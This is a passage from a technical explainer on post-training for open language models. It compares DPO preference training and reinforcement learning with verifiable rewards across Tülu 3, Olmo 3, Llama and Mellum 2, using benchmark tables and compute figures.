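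Tülu 3 also tests starting RLVR directly from a supervised fine-tuned model. On the GSM8K training problems, this run reached the same reward as a run that started after DPO, but it moved further from its starting point. The run that started after DPO usually did better on test problems.

### Pairs from a strong and a weak model in Olmo 3

A year later, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) described Ai2's next pipeline, for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think versions write out long reasoning before they answer. Most developers of other open reasoning models had skipped some of the pipeline's stages. For example, OpenThoughts3 used only supervised fine-tuning, and SmolLM3 added DPO but no reinforcement learning.

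For the DPO stage, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response to each of 200,000 prompts and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team calls this delta learning because the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, so the better one doesn't have to be excellent. Nobody rated the responses or checked their answers. In the programming example, this would mean preferring program A to program D because a better programmer wrote it, without running the tests.

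About a fifth of the prompts were math or coding problems, so the team did not reserve such tasks for reinforcement learning. An experiment with a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model shows the effect of the preference pairs. The average covers ten benchmarks. AIME is an American high-school math competition.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
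| Qwen3-32B, author of the chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, author of the rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo after supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen responses made it worse on every benchmark, while DPO on the same responses, paired with weaker ones, raised its average score by 2.6 points. The pairs helped even though both responses came from other models, whereas Yan and colleagues had found that DPO worked best on pairs the model wrote itself.

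The IFEval score fell by 4.5 points, which may be due to how the pairs were made. The two Qwen models' scores were closest on this benchmark. If their errors were unrelated, Qwen3-32B would succeed where Qwen3-0.6B failed on about 60% of AIME problems but only 33% of IFEval prompts. On more than half of the IFEval prompts, both models would follow the instructions, so a checker would score their responses equally, but DPO would still treat the smaller model's response as worse.

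### Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

The last stage used about 105,000 prompts and a modified form of GRPO. Math and instruction following supplied about 30,000 prompts each, coding 23,000 and general chat 21,000. For math, a program compared the answer with a reference solution. An instruction-following response earned a reward only if it satisfied every rule in the prompt. For code, the team tried both rewards from the running example, the share of tests passed and the all-or-nothing check.

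Chat responses have no such check, so a language model judge scored them between 0 and 1, and the reinforcement learning stage used these scores alongside verifiable rewards. Training on IFEval-style prompts alone had raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and mixing in the other tasks prevented the drop.

The team removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation and replaced groups in which every response had the same reward. They also dropped the KL penalty, so this stage no longer optimizes the KL-penalized objective from which DPO is derived. For the smaller model, they first sampled eight responses to each prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

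These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which Ai2 continued the same run from 750 to 2,300 steps. IFBench is a harder test of instruction following.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
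| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement on LiveCodeBench, and reinforcement learning accounts for all of the improvement in instruction following. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but that gain gradually disappeared during reinforcement learning. The longer reinforcement learning run raised the AIME score by another 5.6 points, and Ettinger and colleagues say that performance was still rising when they ran out of computing power.

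Reinforcement learning contributed much more to Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a model of the same size that answers without a long reasoning trace. Its AIME 2025 score was 8.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 with reinforcement learning.

### Skipping DPO or running it first

Scores after successive stages don't show how the model would have done if one stage had been skipped. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of skipping DPO by running 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO beforehand.

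| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning and RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Skipping DPO lowered the average score by 2.2 points. Adding RLVR after DPO raised the average by 1.4 points, and nearly half of that gain came from IFEval. RLVR lowered the DPO model's LiveCodeBench score by 1.7 points. On IFEval and one other benchmark, the version without DPO scored higher, but by less than one point, and each result comes from a single run.

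One possible reason DPO helps is that it increases the number of problems the model can solve in several attempts. On AIME, the DPO model solved more problems than the fine-tuned one even when each had 32 attempts. When a model can solve more problems at least occasionally, reinforcement learning has more successes to reinforce.

DPO and RLVR are complementary in this pipeline, since the model did best with both. But DPO might also have been able to learn from the checkers, because the two stages differed in their prompts, responses and labels as well as their losses. Skipping DPO also removed the 400,000 responses by the two Qwen models, while skipping RLVR removed the checkers and all fresh samples. Isolating the effect of the loss would require giving DPO the same checkers and fresh responses, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in the math experiment where online DPO matched GRPO.

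### Other orders in released models

DPO doesn't always come before reinforcement learning, and Meta changed its approach between two generations of Llama. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta trained Llama 3 (July 2024) in six rounds without online reinforcement learning. In each round, a reward model selected the best of several sampled responses, and Meta trained the model on the selected responses and then applied DPO.

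For Llama 4, Meta used light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information, lists the same three stages. Meta explains in its announcement, quoted in the technical notes page *llama 4*, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model". A model that has narrowed its range of answers may produce groups of similar attempts with identical rewards, which give reinforcement learning little signal to learn from.

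After DPO, the Olmo model's choice of next token was less varied, as Meta's concern would suggest, but the model solved more problems over many attempts and was a better starting point for RLVR. DPO's effect probably depends on the preference pairs and on how long training lasts. Olmo's pairs contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning, and Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping DPO early was important.

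Their comparison doesn't include DPO after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether Meta's order would have worked better for Olmo. A final DPO stage might have recovered the points Olmo lost on AlpacaEval, but it might also have lowered its IFEval score again.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage has two separate runs with a variant of GRPO, one for a model that answers directly and one for a model that reasons before answering.

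### Reasons for dividing the work

Tülu 3 used DPO largely because it took less compute than PPO. Lambert and colleagues compared the two on the same preference data and got similar average scores, with DPO slightly ahead, though they note that more tuning might have improved PPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. Because they had many data mixtures to test, they used DPO for preferences and kept PPO mainly for the tasks with a checker.

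The final DPO and reinforcement learning runs also differed in compute. For the small Tülu model, DPO took 10 hours and RLVR 65 hours, both on eight GPUs. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, DPO with a full search for the best learning rate took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days, and the extension to Olmo 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The DPO figures exclude the compute used to generate the responses in the pairs.

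Long reasoning traces slow reinforcement learning because they take a long time to generate. Olmo 3's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during this stage. Even with 20 machines generating responses and eight training on them, the training machines were idle 75% of the time because new responses weren't ready. Changes such as updating the weights while responses were still in progress more than tripled generation speed. Online DPO would have the same bottleneck because it also samples fresh responses.

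The available models and checkers also shaped the two pipelines. Tülu 3's method of making preference pairs needs responses from a varied pool of models. Few open models with fully visible reasoning were available when Ai2 built Olmo 3, so the team instead paired responses from a large and a small model in the same family. Tülu 3's RLVR stage covered only math and instruction following because those had simple checkers, and the team left more complex checkers to future work.

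Meta's warning about over-constraining the model comes closest to a reason of principle, but it concerns DPO's effect on later training, not whether DPO can learn from a checker. All of Mellum 2's reinforcement learning prompts have a programmatic check, so its developers chose RLVR over RLHF to avoid training a reward model whose errors could dominate the updates. Tülu 3's results support this concern, because they were noisier when reward-model scores were added to the checker's reward. But DPO doesn't need a reward model either, and pairs of passing and failing responses would avoid the same errors.
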